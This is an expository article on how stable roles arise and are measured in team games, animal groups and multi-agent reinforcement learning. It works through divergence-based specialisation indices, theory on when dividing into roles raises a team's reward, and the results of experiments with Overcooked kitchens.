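# Stable roles in team games: what the design dictates and what players learn

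## What a role is and how roles are measured

In many team games, players have distinct jobs. One footballer keeps goal while another waits near the opposing penalty area. In online fantasy games, one character heals the others and another draws the enemy's attacks. In League of Legends, a computer game between two teams of five, each team usually sends one member, the jungler, to hunt monsters in the area between the main paths. The rules create some of these jobs, and players develop the others. Researchers in sports science, biology and artificial intelligence have studied how such divisions of labour arise and how long they last.

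In football, some roles come from the laws of the game and others from the people who play and coach it. The laws require each side to name a goalkeeper, who alone may handle the ball in open play, and only inside the team's own penalty area. The other ten players have identical rights under the laws, which do not mention left-backs, holding midfielders or strikers. Coaches and players developed those positions and have rearranged them many times, although the offside law and the size of the pitch make some arrangements far better than others. A spectator would see something like eleven roles, but could not easily tell from the play how many of them the laws require.

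### Roles, structures and occupants

A *role* is a recurring pattern of behaviour that one team member performs and that complements what the others do. Eleven children who all chase the ball show a recurring pattern, but they have no roles because their running doesn't complement anyone else's. Wu, Dale and Hawkins (2024), in *Group Coordination Catalyzes Individual and Cultural Intelligence*, use "complementarity" for a group's ability to take up specialised roles flexibly while working towards a common goal. They argue that people adopt new roles for the task at hand more readily than social insects do. Researchers choose how long a pattern must recur before it counts as a role. In *ROMA* (2020), a method for training teams of artificial agents, an agent's role may change with what it currently sees, as long as its behaviour over a longer stretch still identifies the role.

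A team's *role structure* is the set of jobs its work is divided into, regardless of who does them. Its *role occupancy* is which player holds each job, and for how long. For example, the laws of football allow an outfield player to change places with the goalkeeper during a stoppage, provided the referee knows. This changes the team's role occupancy but not its role structure. *SoccerCPD* (2022), a match analysis program that works from recordings of players' positions, makes the same distinction. It first divides each half into periods with a constant formation, then divides those into periods in which every player keeps the same place in the formation. It treats short-lived switches between players as noise around the coach's plan.

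Biologists disagree about whether to use the phrase "division of labour" for social insects. Gordon (2015), in *From division of labor to the collective behavior of social insects*, wants to drop it because ants and bees move between tasks as conditions change, and few of them specialise for long. "An ant is a forager when it forages," she writes. Jeanne (2016), in *Division of labor is not a process or a misleading concept*, defends the phrase, arguing that it does not name a process that turns individuals into lasting specialists. Much of the disagreement seems to disappear when the set of roles is distinguished from who fills them. A colony in which some ants forage while others tend the brood has a role structure, even if no ant keeps its job until the next day.

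Roles also differ in where they come from. A *designed role* is one that the rules impose or reward. The strictest form is the compulsory class. The player picks a character before the match, and the software gives that character abilities, such as healing, that nobody else has from then on. A looser form is the rewarded position, which anyone may fill but which brings a benefit only if someone does, for instance because the game grants a bonus that one team member can usefully collect. A *convention* is a division of jobs that players follow because they expect the others to follow it, though another division would also work. For example, if one of two cooks always fetches ingredients and the other always serves, they could swap jobs and feed just as many guests.

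We can place a role on this range by considering what would happen if the team tried to do without it. If the role is a compulsory class, the software prevents this. If it is a rewarded position, the team can drop it but loses something even if all the players agree to the change. If it is a pure convention, the team loses something only if the players fail to change together. Most real roles are mixtures. The laws of football don't require a striker, but the value of goals makes it useful to have someone far forward, and whether a team uses one striker or two is largely fashion.

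### How artificial players learn

Much of the evidence on how roles arise comes from artificial players, because experimenters can make them identical at the start and run the same match thousands of times. Most of these players, called agents, learn by *reinforcement learning*, which is training by trial and error. The agent observes its situation, acts, and receives a number, the reward. Nobody shows it the right move. Instead, an algorithm adjusts the agent so that actions which tended to precede high rewards become more likely. The goal of training is to maximise the agent's expected total reward, $\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. For example, a cooking agent that earns a point per soup bumps into counters at first, but learns to cook quickly after a great many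 attempts.

An agent learns a *policy*, the rule by which it picks an action from what it observes. The rule is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each action, such as a 90 per cent chance of stepping left when the agent is in a particular spot holding an onion. Each team member may have its own network, or all of them may share one (parameter sharing). Members that share a network can still act differently because they observe different things. *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?* (Amir, Bettini and Prorok, 2025) distinguishes teams with distinct policies from teams whose single policy receives different inputs, such as a label indicating each agent's role. Agents can also differ in ways outside the policy. *Heterogeneity in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists differences in what agents can observe, what their actions do to the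 world and what earns them reward. A designer sets these differences and can use them to create roles, while agents can learn differences in policy.

In cooperative games, agents commonly receive a *shared reward*, a single score given to every member of the team. When a soup reaches the counter, the agent that chopped and the agent that carried earn the same point. Because every job earns the same reward, no agent can gain by taking a better-rewarded one. But the score contains little information about who contributed what. An agent that stood idle while its partner cooked also gets the point, so the learning algorithm needs many games to detect that idling did not help.

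*Self-play* is training in which agents learn by playing with or against copies of themselves, or agents trained alongside them. It gives a learner opponents that improve at its own pace. When the agents are teammates, each adapts to the habits of a partner that is still changing. Suppose one of two cooks happens to fetch slightly more often early in training. Its partner may then do better by serving slightly more, which makes fetching more worthwhile for the first cook. This small chance difference can grow into a stable division of roles, and another training run may settle on the reverse.

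### Counting who does what

To say how far a team has divided its work, an observer can log what each player does, sort the log into categories, and compare the players' shares. Write $P_i(a)$ for the share of player $i$'s actions that fall into category $a$, and $M$ for the average of these distributions over the $N$ players. The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the average distance of the players from that average:

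$$\mathrm{JSD}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P_i\,\|\,M),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)=\sum_a P(a)\log_2\frac{P(a)}{M(a)}$$

The measure is 0 when all players have the same mix of actions. *Predicting Multi-Agent Specialization via Task Parallelizability* (Mieczkowski, Mon-Williams and colleagues, 2025) used it to tell specialist pairs from generalist pairs among agents trained on the cooking game Overcooked.

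If one cook spends 80 per cent of its actions on fetching and 20 per cent on serving, and another does the opposite, their average is 50/50. The first cook's distance from that average is $0.8\log_2(0.8/0.5)+0.2\log_2(0.2/0.5)=0.542-0.264=0.278$, and the second cook's is the same by symmetry, so the divergence is about 0.28 bits. This may seem low when each cook sticks to one job four times out of five, but the divergence rises fastest near complete separation. A 90/10 split gives 0.53 bits, and only complete separation gives 1.

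The number has a second reading that makes it easier to interpret. Draw one action at random, with each player equally likely to be its author, and let $X$ be who acted and $Y$ what was done. The *mutual information* between $X$ and $Y$ is the amount by which learning the one reduces uncertainty about the other. Since the chance of drawing player $i$ and action $a$ together is $P_i(a)/N$,

$$I(X;Y)=\sum_{i,a}\frac{P_i(a)}{N}\log_2\frac{P_i(a)/N}{(1/N)\,M(a)}=\mathrm{JSD}$$

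In the kitchen, fetching and serving are equally likely if you don't know which cook acted, so the uncertainty about the action is 1 bit. Knowing the cook changes the odds to 80/20 and lowers the uncertainty to 0.72 bits, a reduction of 0.28 bits.

This reading also sets the maximum. With $N$ equally likely players, an action can reveal at most $\log_2 N$ bits about who took it, which is 1 bit for a pair, 2.32 for a team of five and 3.46 for a football side. Mieczkowski and colleagues give 1.0 as the value for fully separate jobs in a team of any size, but that is right only for two players and logarithms to base 2. Their own experiments used pairs, so the error did not affect their results. Anyone comparing teams of different sizes should divide the divergence by $\log_2 N$, or calculate it for each pair of players and average over pairs. *MEAL* (2025), a benchmark in which agents learn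 a sequence of cooking tasks, uses the pairwise average. The two methods give different results when some players share a job. If two of four cooks only fetch and the other two only serve, the four-way divergence is 1 bit out of a possible 2, or one half, while the average over pairs is two thirds.

How distinct players' roles appear depends on the categories used to compare them. Mieczkowski and colleagues' agents could only move, interact or wait. A fetcher and a server might look much alike on those raw commands, so the researchers first translated the commands into seven kitchen actions, such as picking up onions or serving soup. *Measuring Implicit Spatial Coordination in Teams* (2025) instead divides the playing area into a grid and compares how often human teammates visit each cell, so two players who do identical work in different rooms count as highly differentiated.

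Simpler scores exist, but they have drawbacks. *Teams without teams* (2026) takes each person's share of activity in their most frequent category and averages these shares over the group. The two cooks score 0.8 on this measure. They would score a perfect 1 if both did nothing but fetch, even though they would then never serve a meal.

### Indices from the study of animals

Biologists also arrived at mutual information, as a way to quantify division of labour. *Normalized mutual entropy in biology* (Gorelick, Bertram and colleagues, 2004) proposed calculating it from a table whose rows are individuals and whose columns are tasks. *Multi-Way Multi-Group Segregation and Diversity Indices* (Gorelick and Bertram, 2010) explains the idea with university departments. If physics employs mostly men and women's studies mostly women, we can predict a lecturer's sex from the department and narrow down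 the department from the lecturer's sex. In a team with roles, we can likewise predict the job from the player.

The index divides the mutual information by the uncertainty that was there to begin with. In the symmetric version, which Ramesh and Taborsky (2026), in *Flexibility in task performance and division of labour*, applied to fish,

$$\mathrm{NME}=\frac{I(X;Y)}{\sqrt{H(X)\,H(Y)}}$$

where $H(X)=-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ is the entropy of the players' shares of the work, and $H(Y)$ that of the jobs' shares. For the 80/20 cooks both entropies are 1 bit, and the index is again 0.28. One can also divide by a single entropy. $I/H(Y)$ is the fraction of the uncertainty about the job that disappears once the player is known, and $I/H(X)$ is the fraction of the uncertainty about the player that disappears once the job is known. The four cooks who work in two pairs score 1 on the first ratio,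 since each cook has only one job, and 0.5 on the second, since each job has two possible holders. The symmetric index gives 0.71. It is worth reporting both directions, as *Behaviourally specialized foragers are less efficient and live shorter lives than generalists* does for wasps that collect fluid, pulp or flesh.

A team can score high even when its players share the load unfairly. If one cook performs 98 of every 100 actions, all fetching, and the other performs the remaining two, both serving, then player and job predict each other perfectly and the index is 1. *Emergent Specialization in Populations of Self-Supervised Collaborative Vision Experts* (2026) encountered this problem with image-recognition networks and added a second measure, utilisation, which is the entropy of the workload divided by its maximum. In the cooking example, utilisation is 0.14. The equal-weight Jensen-Shannon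 divergence has the same limitation, because it first converts each player's log into percentages. *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026), which compares centralised with decentralised ways of organising agents, notes that its own figures describe the mix of work and not its volume.

### When players trade jobs

If one cook fetches for the first half of a match and serves for the second, while the partner does the reverse, each spends half its actions on each job over the whole match. The two distributions are identical, so the divergence and the mutual-entropy index are both 0. Two cooks who picked a job at random every few seconds would get the same score. But the first pair is completely specialised at every moment, and the divergence within either half is 1 bit.

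The zero correctly describes occupancy over the whole match, but it doesn't show whether a role structure existed. Detecting one requires looking at shorter stretches. *Spatial fidelity of workers predicts collective response to disturbance*, a study of bee colonies, computed Gorelick's index both for each day separately and for all days pooled. High daily values with a low pooled value would mean that the jobs persist while their holders change. The stretches cannot be too short, however. If each stretch contains only one action per player, two cooks who choose at random will differ half the time by chance and average 0.5 bits.

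Another approach is to add time to the table as a third variable. Gorelick and Bertram extend their index to three variables and work through a case with two departments, two sexes and two races that has the same structure as the half-time swap. No two of the variables are associated, but the three together show one bit of association. The overall index, an average over the full table and all its collapsed versions, is 0.17 for this pattern and 0.33 for the pattern that corresponds to players keeping their jobs in both halves.

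A more direct measure follows each individual. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) defines a switching rate, the fraction of steps at which an agent's action differs from its previous one, and calls 1 minus that rate persistence. Some persistence arises by chance, especially when one job makes up most of the work. Duarte, Pen and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of self-organized division of labor in a response threshold model*, correct for this:

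$$D=\frac{\bar q}{p_1^2+p_2^2}-1$$

Here $\bar q$ is the average probability that an individual repeats its last task, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two tasks' shares of all the work done. $D$ is 0 when individuals choose tasks at random and $-1$ when they strictly alternate. Its maximum depends on the mix of tasks, as Kreider, Janzen and colleagues (2022) note in *Resource sharing is sufficient for the emergence of division of labour*. If individuals always repeat their last task, $D$ is 1 when both tasks are equally common but only 0.47 when one task makes up 80 per cent of the work.

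For two players who perform 100 actions each, the scores come out as follows (where choices are random, the figures are those that long matches approach):

| What the two players do | JSD, whole match | JSD, average of halves | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One always fetches, the other always serves | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| They trade jobs at half-time | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Both fetch in the first half, both serve in the second | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
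| Each chooses 80/20 or 20/80 at random every time | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Each chooses 50/50 at random every time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

$D$ is not enough on its own, because the players in the third row are very persistent but never divide any labour. Kreider and colleagues define division of labour as consistency within individuals together with variability between them. They note that a single number cannot easily capture both, so they calculated four indices.

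Ramesh and Taborsky measured division of labour and consistency separately in cichlids. They gave eleven groups of ten fish two tasks at once, clearing sand from a shelter and driving off an egg predator, and repeated the test three times. Division of labour between size classes ranged from almost none in some groups to nearly complete in others. Consistency was poor. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the same classes do the same amount of work in every repeat, averaged 0.18 for digging and 0.10 for defence. The observers could tell fish apart only by size, so they may have missed individuals within a class that kept to the same task.

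A team's results can't replace measures of its roles. In *MEAL*, agents kept delivering soup while their division of the work changed, and a soup counts the same whoever cooked it. Football players constantly swap places during play, and *Statistical analysis of team formation and player roles in football* (2025) includes measures of the role-swapping rate in its list of what the field still needs to develop.

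### Comparing policies instead of actions

With artificial players there is another option, because the experimenter has the policy itself. Two agents may log different actions merely because they stood in different places. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, therefore give both agents the same observation and compare their responses. They collect a set $\mathcal{O}$ of observations that team members met during trial games and define the behavioural distance between agents $i$ and $j$ as

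$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big)$$

where $\pi_i(o)$ is the distribution over actions that agent $i$'s policy gives for observation $o$. The Wasserstein distance $W_2$ measures the least effort needed to reshape one distribution into the other, as if probability were sand. For agents that always respond with one definite action, it reduces to the ordinary distance between the two actions. *System Neural Diversity* (SND) is the average over all pairs in a team of $n$:

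$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}d(i,j)$$

Bettini and colleagues tested SND on simulated robots that had to drive to assigned goals. When every robot had its own goal, SND stayed about level as the team grew, at 1.51 for two robots and 1.43 for eight. Hierarchic Social Entropy, an older measure from robotics, rose from 1.51 to 5.21 over the same range. When the robots shared only two goals, more of them did the same thing as the team grew, and SND fell from 1.49 for two robots to 0.81 for eight. SND thus reflects redundancy, much as the pairwise Jensen-Shannon average does. Unlike that average, it has no upper limit, so a value of 1.5 is hard to interpret without another value from the same game.

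SND does detect the half-time swap if the cooks can observe the clock, because their policies then differ at every observation in both halves and the distance between them is large. It misses the division of jobs when both cooks have the same policy, "whoever is nearer the stove cooks", and one of them always starts nearer. Their logs will show a clear division of jobs, but their SND will be 0. For teams that share one network, *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) modifies the measure by attaching each robot's description of its own abilities to the observation before comparing the outputs, so that the measure also includes differences that come from the input.

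The method also requires that all agents observe the same kinds of things and choose from the same actions. *Graph-SND* (2026), which computes the score with less computation, restates this condition and excludes agents with different actions. The distance between a healer and an archer with different abilities is therefore undefined, so the measure can't be used for many games with compulsory classes. It can't be used for human players either, because nobody can observe how likely a striker would have been to take each possible action in response to everything the goalkeeper saw.

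A high diversity score also doesn't mean that the team needed its diversity. In one of Bettini and colleagues' tasks, two identical robots joined by a rod with an off-centre weight had to pass through a gap in a wall. A pair with separate networks and a pair with one shared network both reached the maximum reward, although their diversity scores differed widely. The shared network had learned to infer from the robots' movements which end of the rod each was on. The pair with separate networks did better only when the experimenters added noise to the robots' observations.

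## When dividing into roles earns more than everyone doing everything

The robots that carried the weighted rod earned as much with one shared policy as with two different ones. In other games, a team that divides its work scores far more than one whose members all do the same thing. One explanation is how the score combines the players' efforts. Another is bottlenecks, such as a kitchen's only pot, where players get in each other's way.

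### How a score combines efforts

Amir and colleagues consider a team of $N$ agents that faces $M$ tasks. Each agent has one unit of effort and puts an amount $r_{ij}$ of it into task $j$, so that

$$r_{ij}\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{j=1}^{M} r_{ij}\le 1$$

Effort is whatever counts towards a task in the game, such as troops sent to a battlefield or closeness to a goal. An agent's *effort allocation* lists its effort on each task. The allocations form a table $A$ with a row for each agent and a column for each task.

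The game turns this table into a score in two steps. An *inner operator* $T_j$ takes the column $a_j$, which holds everyone's effort on task $j$, and returns a score for that task. An *outer operator* $U$ then combines the task scores into the team's reward:

$$R(A)=U\big(T_1(a_1),\dots,T_M(a_M)\big)$$

Swapping agents or tasks must not change either operator's result, and neither result may fall when someone works harder. The simplest examples are the minimum, the average and the maximum. If one alert guard is enough to hold a gate, the gate's score is the maximum of the guards' efforts. If several people have to lift a piano together, the score is closer to the minimum.

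Now compare two teams. In the homogeneous team all agents have the same allocation, and $R_{\text{hom}}$ is the best score such a team can reach. In the heterogeneous team each agent may choose its own allocation, and the best score is $R_{\text{het}}$. The *heterogeneity gain* is the difference:

$$\Delta R=R_{\text{het}}-R_{\text{hom}}$$

It can't be negative, because agents who are free to differ may also choose to be alike.

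Suppose two guards protect two gates, and each guard has one unit of effort to divide between them. A gate's score is the larger of the two guards' efforts there, and the team's score is the lower of the two gate scores. If the guards must behave alike, they do best by splitting their effort evenly, which gives both gates and the team a score of 1/2. If each guard takes a different gate, both gates and the team score 1, a gain of 1/2.

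Suppose instead that two people tend two fires, and a fire's score is the average effort they put into it. The team's score is again that of the worse fire. If both people divide their time equally, each fire scores 1/2. If each takes one fire, each fire still scores 1/2, the average of 1 and 0, so the gain is 0. But if each person has to stay at one fire for the whole game, two people who choose the same fire leave the other untended and score 0, while two who separate still score 1/2. The gain is now 1/2, although the scoring rule hasn't changed. People who followed the same rule could recover half of this gain by each tossing a coin to choose a fire, since they would end up at different fires half the time.

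The table below shows the gains for two agents and two tasks under all nine combinations. The first figure in each cell applies when agents can split their effort, and the second when they cannot.

| Team's score | Least effort counts per task | Average effort counts | Best effort counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse task | 0; 0 | 0; 1/2 | 1/2; 1 |
| Average of the tasks | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 1/2; 1/2 |
| Better task | 0; 0 | 0; 0 | 0; 0 |

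When agents can divide their effort among tasks and each task is scored by the largest effort any one agent puts into it, Amir and colleagues give the gain from dividing into roles as $(M-1)/M$ for $M$ tasks, whether the team's reward is the minimum or the average of the task scores. This formula requires at least as many agents as tasks, a condition they omit. Two agents with four tasks gain only 1/4, not the 3/4 the formula gives, because the best they can do is take two tasks each. The omission did not affect their own tests, which never had more tasks than agents.

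### Why curvature matters

The table follows a pattern that holds for many more operators than these three. To state it, we need a way to say that one distribution of effort is more unequal than another. A list of numbers $x$ *majorises* a list $y$ with the same total if, for every $k$, the $k$ largest entries of $x$ add up to at least as much as the $k$ largest entries of $y$. For example, $(1,0)$ majorises $(0.7,0.3)$, which majorises $(0.5,0.5)$. A function $f$ is *Schur-convex* if

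$$x \text{ majorises } y\;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\ge f(y)$$

and *Schur-concave* if the last inequality points the other way. A Schur-convex task score therefore goes up, or at least never down, when the same total effort comes from fewer people. The maximum is Schur-convex and the minimum is Schur-concave. The average is both, since it depends only on the total.

If every inner operator is Schur-concave and agents can split their effort, then $\Delta R=0$. Suppose every member of a team switches to the team's average allocation. Each task still receives the same total effort, now spread evenly, so no task score falls and neither does the team's reward. The team is now homogeneous, so homogeneous teams can match any other. The argument fails when effort can't be split. If one agent works only on the first fire and another only on the second, their average allocation is half the effort on each,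 which neither agent can carry out.

If every inner operator is strictly Schur-convex, and the outer operator rises whenever any task score rises, then $\Delta R>0$ unless the best homogeneous plan is for everyone to work full-time on the same task. The proof reverses the averaging step by gathering the scattered efforts so that as many agents as possible work on a single task, which raises the task scores. This step changes nothing when everyone already works full-time on the same task.

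A numerical example shows why the exception matters. Let a cook who spends a share $r$ of the day on a dish produce $r^2$ portions, as might happen if each dish takes time to set up. Half a day then yields a quarter of a portion, and two half-days yield half a portion. Two cooks who take one dish each make one portion of each. If the restaurant's score is the total number of portions, they score 2, but two cooks who both make soup all day also score 2, so roles bring no gain. Suppose instead that customers want variety, and the score is the sum of the square roots of the two outputs. Cooks who take one dish each still score 2. If both cooks spend the same share $c$ of the day on soup and the rest on the other dish, they score $\sqrt{2c^2}+\sqrt{2(1-c)^2}=\sqrt2\approx1.41$ whatever $c$ is, so roles gain about 0.59.

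The outer operator favours balanced task scores because the square root is concave. For the opposite case, Amir and colleagues prove that $\Delta R=0$ if the outer operator is strictly Schur-convex, the task scores always add up to the same constant, and a task without effort scores 0. Such an operator gives the highest reward when one task has the entire score, and a homogeneous team can achieve this by putting everyone on that task.

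Roles therefore help most when one committed player is worth more than two half-committed ones and the team needs all of its tasks done. For operators that add up a function $g$ of each player's effort, the first condition can be checked just by testing whether $g$ is convex. In Colonel Blotto, a game in which commanders spread troops over several battlefields, only the total number of troops on each battlefield matters, so a team's commanders can all use the same split without doing worse against a fixed opponent. Dividing up the battlefields could help if troops from different commanders fought badly together.

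In level-based foraging, a test game in which agents collect food on a grid, an agent can stand on only one square at a time. Suppose four agents face two items, and each item takes two agents to lift. If all four behave alike, they crowd around one item, but if they split into pairs, they can collect both.

### Whether learning agents obtain the gain

These results concern the best possible allocations, which learners may not find. Amir and colleagues trained teams with a separate network for each agent and teams with one shared network, and measured the gain as the difference in reward. They began with a game in which four agents chose how to allocate effort over four tasks, without observing anything. When each agent had to pick a single task, the gains matched the predictions exactly: 1 when each task was scored by its best effort and the team by its worst task, 0.75 when each task was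 scored by its best effort and the team by the average across tasks, and 0.25 when each task was scored by its average effort and the team by its worst task. When agents could split their effort, the two gains predicted to be 0.75 were 0.69 and 0.72.

The next game, multi-goal capture, added movement. Two simulated robots steered towards two goals, and each robot's effort for a goal was its relative closeness to it. A robot at distances $d_1$ and $d_2$ from the goals put $d_2/(d_1+d_2)$ into the first. When only the best effort counted for each goal, separate networks gained 0.21 over a shared network if the worse goal set the team's reward, and 0.12 if the reward was the average of the two goals. The other seven combinations of rules gave gains between −0.08 and 0.01. Under the worse-goal rule, robots with a shared network both drove to the midpoint between the goals, while robots with separate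 networks took one goal each. The robots with separate networks also swerved apart instead of driving straight, because a robot could raise its score by moving away from its partner's goal.

In a game of tag, two learning chasers pursued two scripted escapees around obstacles. A chaser's effort on an escapee counted as 0 until it caught that escapee and 1 afterwards. When effort cannot be split, the theory predicts a gain under three of the nine reward rules. Two of these gains were clear. The gain was 3.47 when the reward required both escapees to be caught by someone, and 1.68 when the reward depended on the chasers' average effort on the worse-chased escapee. The third was 0.36 with a standard deviation of 1.44 over nine training runs, which is weak evidence of any gain. With eight chasers and three escapees, the two rules the researchers picked as likely to favour roles gave gains of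 1.24 and 0.11, while three comparison rules all gave negative values.

The football test is closest to ordinary team games. Two learning players started at midfield, with the ball ahead of them and a scripted opponent chasing it from behind them. Both received a reward when the ball moved towards the goal and the opponent stayed away from it. Amir and colleagues added a bonus for two jobs, staying close to the ball and staying close to the opponent, and tried four ways of combining them. When only the best effort at each job counted, separate networks gained 1.76 if the worse-covered job set the bonus and 1.18 if the average did. One player went for the ball and the other blocked the opponent. With the other two bonuses, which the theory predicts will not favour roles, the gains were 0.01 and −0.08. The advantage of separate networks in this drill came from the bonus, not the football reward,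 so the division of labour is a designed role in the sense used earlier. The theorems don't strictly apply here because they cover only the bonus, not the whole reward.

The measured gain also depended on what the robots could observe. Amir and colleagues gave the robots in multi-goal capture a sensor that detected other robots nearby, and as they extended its range, the measured gain shrank to zero. Dividing up was as valuable as before, but robots with a shared network could now see each other and choose different goals, so they didn't need separate networks to do so. The measured gain can therefore be zero either because dividing into roles doesn't increase the reward or because the teams with shared and separate networks have both found roles.

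### Searching for rewards that favour roles

Amir and colleagues also turned the question round and asked which version of a game makes roles most worthwhile. Their algorithm, Heterogeneity Gain Parameter Search (HetGPS), works on a game with adjustable settings $\theta$. It lets a team with separate networks and a team with a shared network play the current version, and computes the difference between their total rewards $G$. It then changes the settings in the direction that increases this difference:

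$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\nabla_\theta\big[G^\theta(\pi_{\text{het}})-G^\theta(\pi_{\text{hom}})\big]$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. Both teams keep training as the settings change, so players have some time to adapt to each version of the game. The method needs a simulator that can calculate how a small change in the settings would alter the reward. With such a simulator, the search adds about 25 per cent to the training time. A designer who wanted a game in which roles bring no advantage could run the same search in the opposite direction.

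In the main test, the settings were the shapes of the two operators in multi-goal capture. Each operator was a *softmax* average,

$$f_t(x)=\sum_i \frac{e^{t x_i}}{\sum_\ell e^{t x_\ell}}\,x_i$$

which is the ordinary average at $t=0$, approaches the maximum as $t$ rises and approaches the minimum as $t$ falls. For two agents and two tasks, with an outer operator at $t\le 0$, Amir and colleagues prove that the gain is at least $e^t/(e^t+1)-1/2$, where $t$ now belongs to the inner operator. This is 0.38 at $t=2$ and 0.49 at $t=5$, close to the 1/2 that the maximum would give.

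When the search started from two plain averages, it made the inner operator more like a maximum and the outer one more like a minimum. It did the same from the opposite arrangement, moving the inner operator from −5 to about 23 and the outer from 5 to about −17 over 100 million steps of play. The result supports the theory in a game with movement, though the search could adjust only two settings and the theory had guided the choice of both. HetGPS could in principle adjust other features too. Amir and colleagues leave open how the rules of movement, as opposed to scoring, affect the value of roles.

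### Bottlenecks in a kitchen

Mieczkowski and colleagues start from those physical limits. They use Overcooked, a commercial computer game in which players share an awkwardly laid out kitchen. In the simplified research version, two cooks move around a grid. They take onions or tomatoes from a pile, put them into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a bowl and carry it to a serving counter. The cooks get a shared reward for each soup. Each cook can make whole soups, or one can fill the pot while the other serves.

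The idea behind their model comes from computing. In 1967 the computer architect Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can work on simultaneously. If that part takes a share $f$ of the running time and the extra processors make it $s$ times faster, the whole program becomes faster by a factor of

$$S=\frac{1}{(1-f)+f/s}$$

With $f=0.8$ and $s=4$, the factor is 2.5. Even unlimited processors could not raise it above 5, because the remaining fifth of the work takes as long as before.

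A recipe has several steps with different limits. Suppose that step $i$ takes a share $f_i$ of the time a lone cook needs, and that at most $C_i$ cooks can do it at once. With $N$ cooks, $\min(N,C_i)$ of them can work on that step, so its time falls to $f_i/\min(N,C_i)$. If the steps follow one another without overlap, adding up these times gives

$$S=\frac{1}{\sum_i f_i/\min(N,C_i)}$$

This is the *task parallelizability*, the greatest speed-up we can expect from $N$ generalists who each make whole soups. Amdahl's formula is the special case with two steps, one that only a single worker can do and one that everyone can share.

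For example, suppose a lone cook spends 12 time steps fetching onions, 10 waiting for the soup to cook and 8 serving it, for a total of 30. Two cooks with two pots can share every step, so the time per soup drops to $6+5+4=15$ and the speed-up is 2. With one pot, they can't share the cooking step, so the time is $6+10+4=20$ and the speed-up is 1.5. If the only path to the onions also fits just one cook at a time, they can't share the fetching either, so the time is $12+10+4=26$ and the speed-up is about 1.15. A second generalist adds very little in this last kitchen, and Mieczkowski and colleagues predict that the cooks will specialise instead.

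They first tested the prediction on two standard sets of games at opposite extremes. In battles from the strategy game StarCraft, any number of agents can do the same thing at once, while in the Multi-Particle Environment, a set of simple movement games, only one agent can do a task at a time. The measured specialisation was close to the prediction in both. They then used kitchens to test the cases in between.

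### What trained cooks did

In Experiment 1, Mieczkowski and colleagues built 3,200 kitchens from 14 floor plans and five recipes, varying the number and position of piles, pots and counters. In each kitchen, they trained a pair of agents with separate networks five times from different random starts and kept the run with the highest reward. They measured how much the two cooks' actions differed using Jensen-Shannon divergence, which ranges from 0 to 1. They counted a pair as specialist if it scored at least 0.5, which happened in 74.9 per cent of the kitchens. Most pairs scored near one end of the scale or the other, with 48.9 per cent above 0.9 and 22.3 per cent below 0.1.

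Kitchens with one pot produced more specialisation than kitchens with two (an average divergence of 0.77 compared with 0.57), while extra bowls or serving counters hardly mattered. Narrow passages also encouraged specialisation. The researchers measured congestion by how many of the shortest routes through a kitchen ran over the same few squares. The divergence averaged 0.61 in the least congested third of this range and 0.86 in the most congested third.

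The effect of the recipe was less regular. Specialisation averaged 0.54, 0.73 and 0.67 for soups with one, two and three ingredients, so the longest recipes did not produce the most. The kind of ingredient seems to have mattered as well as the number. A soup of one onion and one tomato gave 0.82, against 0.65 for a soup of two onions. No kitchen had more than one tomato pile, which may have created another bottleneck.

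Across the kitchens, predicted parallelizability and measured divergence had a correlation of −0.486. The sign is as predicted, but the correlation accounts for only about a quarter of the variation. The researchers also used the prediction to classify pairs as specialists or generalists, and 74.2 per cent of these classifications were correct. Calling every pair specialist would have been about as accurate. Only 46 per cent of the generalist classifications were correct.

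Larger kitchens also had more specialisation, even after the researchers accounted for bottlenecks. Experiment 2 removed the effect of size by making every kitchen 5×5 squares. It used six floor plans, one or two pots, four arrangements of the stations and three onion recipes, with ten training runs for each combination. Only 57.9 per cent of the pairs specialised. The average divergence was 0.68 with one pot and 0.28 with two. It was 0.75 in kitchens with a long divider, while the averages for the other five floor plans ranged from 0.30 to 0.40.

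The correlation strengthened to −0.667, and the prediction was correct for 90.9 per cent of the test cases. Both figures rest on few data points. Averaging over the station arrangements leaves only 36 combinations of floor plan, pots and recipe, and the reported significance of the correlation is consistent with that number. Ten correct answers out of eleven would produce the reported accuracy and precision, so the test set was probably tiny. The pot effect is more convincing because it appeared in both experiments.

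### Cooks who take turns

The formula compares two generalists with one cook working alone. It has no term for a pair of specialists, so it can show that generalists obstruct each other but not that specialists would do better. It also assumes that the steps of a recipe never overlap, so, as Mieczkowski and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't cover generalists who switch jobs.

Such generalists can work as fast as specialists. Suppose a kitchen has a fetching station and a serving station, each with room for one cook and each taking 15 time steps per dish. If the second cook starts half a cycle late, one can fetch while the other serves, and then they swap. Together they finish a dish every 15 steps, as fast as a pair in which one always fetches and the other always serves. The formula gives a speed-up of 1 for this kitchen, which wrongly implies that a second generalist adds nothing.

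The theory of effort allocations leads to the same conclusion. Let a station's score be the total effort there, up to a limit of 1. The score depends only on the total, so it is Schur-concave, and the gain from roles is 0 if the cooks can split their time. At any one moment, however, a cook can't be in two places, and two cooks who both fetch achieve less than two who separate. The bottleneck therefore creates a role structure but doesn't determine role occupancy. Keeping the same cook in the same job is worthwhile only if there is some other reason for it, such as a long walk between the stations or work that goes faster with practice.

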